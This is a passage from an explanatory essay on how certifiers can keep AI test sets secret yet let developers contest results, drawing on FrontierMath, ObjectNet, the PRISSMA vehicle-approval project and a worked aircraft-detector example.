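Publishing test problems gives more people the chance to find errors, though it does not guarantee that anyone finds them quickly. Readers could not check FrontierMath's hidden problems, but a reader noticed a nonsensical formula in one of the first public samples and reported it to the problem's author, who confirmed the mistake in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*.

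Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed similar. The faulty version was therefore still fairly reliable for ranking models, but not for deciding whether a model meets a fixed limit.

Suppose a detector misses 2% of aircraft, and 3% of the labels in the certifier's set are so badly placed that even a correct detection counts as a miss. The measured miss rate is 0.97 × 2% + 3% ≈ 4.9%, so the detector fails a 4% limit even though its true miss rate is below it. If the limit were 0.1%, even a perfect detector would fail. The developer could not find the cause because it cannot see the labels.

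### Whether the hidden set matches the developer's domain

A developer may also complain that the certifier tested the wrong thing. TÜV Austria, a certification company, tries to prevent this by defining the domain before the test. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*. The method requires a precise statistical definition of the domain, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and a test on independent samples from that domain. Common faults they found in practice include inadequate domain definitions and leaked data.

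For an aircraft detector, the certifier and the developer could agree in writing on the airspace, the weather, the range of bank angles and how often each condition occurs. The certifier can then collect images without showing any of them to the developer. The developer learns from the agreement which conditions the test will cover, but has to know those anyway to build the detector.

The camera is harder to specify in writing. A light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan, seen from 1,500 metres, is about 23 pixels wide near the centre of an image that is 4,000 pixels across and covers a 60-degree field of view. If the certifier's camera has the same field of view but its images are only 2,000 pixels across, the aircraft is about 12 pixels wide. A detector built for the first camera might miss it, and the result would be weak evidence of how the detector performs in service.

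The certifier could reduce sharp images to the resolution of a coarser camera, but it cannot add detail that its own camera did not record. The two cameras' images would also differ in colour, lens distortion and exposure. The certifier would do better to fly with the developer's camera, which the developer can supply without learning where or when the flights take place. To test several developers' detectors, the certifier could mount the developers' cameras side by side and record each encounter with all of them.

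New cameras also shorten the time a hidden test set stays representative. A certifier would have to drop images from cameras no longer in use, as Gariel and colleagues did, because even images that have stayed secret may no longer resemble those the detector will be given.

### Public images with a licence

Some test makers publish their data and rely on rules to keep it out of training. In 2019 researchers at MIT and IBM released ObjectNet, a collection of 50,000 photographs of household objects. People took the photographs at home, following instructions on how to rotate each object, which viewpoint to use and which background to choose. Models that did well on ImageNet lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy on ObjectNet, so it is a useful test of unusual poses.

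ObjectNet's licence forbids using the photographs to tune a model's parameters. Each photograph also has a one-pixel red border, which testers remove when they run a model. If a copy turns up in a training set with its border intact, an auditor can recognise it.

ObjectNet's photographs are public, so anyone can check the labels, and a developer who disputes a result can point to the image. But the licence depends on developers' honesty, because an auditor can look for red borders only in training data that the company shares, and cropping removes the border. The licence also does not stop a developer from studying the failures and collecting similar images. ObjectNet is therefore a good diagnostic set for honest developers, but a certifier could not rely on it when a lot of money depends on the decision.

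### Images that do not exist yet

A certifier can avoid years of secrecy by taking the test images after the developer has handed over the model, so that no engineer could have seen them beforehand. The organisers of the annual Conference on Machine Translation have done something similar by building new tests from recent news articles. After the decision, the certifier can publish the whole set so that anyone can look for errors, then collect new images for the next applicant.

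New test sets add cost and make results harder to compare. The choice of images alone moved ImageNet scores by 14 points, so an applicant could fail because its set was harder than the last one. To account for this, the certifier would have to run the same older detector on every new set, as a developer does after replacing validation images. Waiting for rare weather could also delay the decision by months.

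### Generated scenarios with hidden details

The French PRISSMA project, which ran from 2021 to 2024, looked for ways to approve vehicles that use AI. In *Second Controlled Environment Test Campaign as Part of the Global Homologation Process*, Regnier, Piperno and colleagues explain that regulators usually approve a driving function after one to ten tests, or 20 to 50 for the most complex functions. They warn that an AI system will learn any known catalogue of critical scenarios, so good results on those scenarios would not show how the vehicle handles others.

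The project's vehicle-testing company, UTAC, therefore designed "overfitting" tests with situations the vehicle should never have met. In one, two pedestrians cross from opposite sides of the road. In another, the car ahead swerves around a cyclist and leaves the tested vehicle little time to react. The tester varies the details at random. For each approval, the tester would choose one to four scenarios, run each twice and check that the vehicle does not do significantly worse than the average vehicle with little or no AI. Authorities would first have to measure that average.

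Eight flawless runs would show with 95% confidence only that a vehicle fails less than 31% of the time in such scenarios. The tests could still expose a vehicle that handles the official scenarios and little else. They will become less effective at this as manufacturers study the published protocol, because manufacturers can practise every type of scenario in it, with only the details unknown.

Regnier and colleagues also suggest that the approval body could give manufacturers secret random scenarios to run in their own simulators. This would allow many more tests than a track does. But the manufacturer would see each scenario and run the test itself, so the approval body would need new scenarios every time and some way to verify the results.

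If an aircraft certifier ran the simulator itself, it could keep the test set secret until the test and let the developer check it afterwards. Before the test, it would publish the image-generating program and the ranges of bank angle, distance and sunlight, but only a hash of the random seed. After the test, it would publish the seed, so the developer could recreate every image, check every label and confirm that the certifier had not changed the test. The certifier would still need some real images, as with any simulated test.

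### Contesting a result without seeing the set

With real images, a developer whose model fails has to trust that the laboratory ran it properly. Small differences in how a model is run can change its score a great deal. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports tests by Epoch AI in which one language model scored between 74% and 80% on one benchmark, depending on the settings. On programming tasks, changing the software that connects GPT-5 to its tools changed its score by up to 11 points. Another model, GLM-4.6, scored around 80% through some hosting companies and below 40% through others.

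NIST's check on public images would catch most such faults in an aircraft detector. The developer would supply a few hundred images with the detector's expected output, and the laboratory would have to reproduce that output on its own equipment before opening the hidden set.

A referee whom both sides accept as an expert should rule on label errors. The referee may see the images but may not describe them to the developer, and should not examine only the misses. Suppose the detector misses 50 of 1,000 labelled aircraft, or 5%, and the limit is 4%. The referee checks only those 50 labels and finds that 11 of them mark birds or empty sky. With those 11 removed, the detector has missed 39 of 989 aircraft, or 3.9%, and passes, although the referee has not checked the other 950 labels for errors.

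But the labelling staff may also have overlooked aircraft. Suppose they overlooked 20, and the detector missed 15 of those. The correct miss rate is then 54 out of 1,009, or 5.4%, and the detector should fail. Reviewing the misses can only remove errors that hurt the developer, so the referee also has to search images where the detector appeared to do well.

The developer also needs protection against a laboratory that changes the labels after an appeal. Before the first test, the laboratory can give the developer a hash of the complete set, which the referee can later recompute to check for changes. If the laboratory corrects any labels, it should rescore earlier applicants, because some may have passed or failed by mistake.

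### Who audits the holder

An auditor can have two people check the labels separately, then use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many errors a laboratory has missed. Suppose the first person finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second person found 12 of the first person's 30, or 40%. If the second person also found 40% of all the errors, their 24 imply a total of about 60. The two lists contain 42 different errors, which leaves about 18 that neither person found. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone to see, as the FrontierMath errors seem to have been.

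The auditor can test the reviewers directly by deliberately moving 50 labels in a copy of the set and counting how many the reviewers notice. An AI model can help check the set, as it did at Epoch, but the laboratory should run the model on its own computers to avoid sending the hidden set to an AI company.

The auditor should also examine who has had access to the images, who has moved between the laboratory and a developer, and who pays the laboratory. The government funds NIST, so NIST doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. Private certification bodies usually charge the companies they assess, which gives them a reason to avoid upsetting a large customer. Epoch approached several possible funders before OpenAI agreed to pay for FrontierMath. A levy on all applicants, whether they pass or fail, would make a laboratory's income depend less on any one result.

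A financially independent laboratory may still need a developer's help. UTAC considered testing a Mercedes with automated driving but had no agreement with the manufacturer to switch the function on in France or to read the vehicle's internal data, so it tested other vehicles. A research project can work only with developers who agree to take part, whereas a certifier can refuse to approve a product until its developer cooperates.

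### Sharing the cost

Regnier and colleagues say that vehicle approval can't require hundreds of physical tests, mainly because of cost. An aircraft certifier who wants 299 encounters with steeply banked aircraft has the same problem, because collecting them would require hiring many types of aircraft and flying over many places. One developer could hardly justify the expense, but a laboratory can use the same images to test many companies' detectors.

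Companies can share a test set without the laboratory needing many more images, provided that each company learns only whether it passed and stops after its first pass. By the earlier calculation for yes-or-no answers, a set shared by a hundred companies with 50 attempts each would need to be only 1.6 times as large as a set for one company. This assumes that the companies do not exchange results while developing their detectors.

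A shared set is also a more valuable target. If one company obtained the images, the laboratory could no longer use them to test any company's detector, and it would have to re-examine every certificate issued since the leak. The laboratory should therefore keep a smaller, unused second set in separate storage. If it suspects a leak, it can run the certified detectors on the second set and look for any that do much worse than they did on the first.
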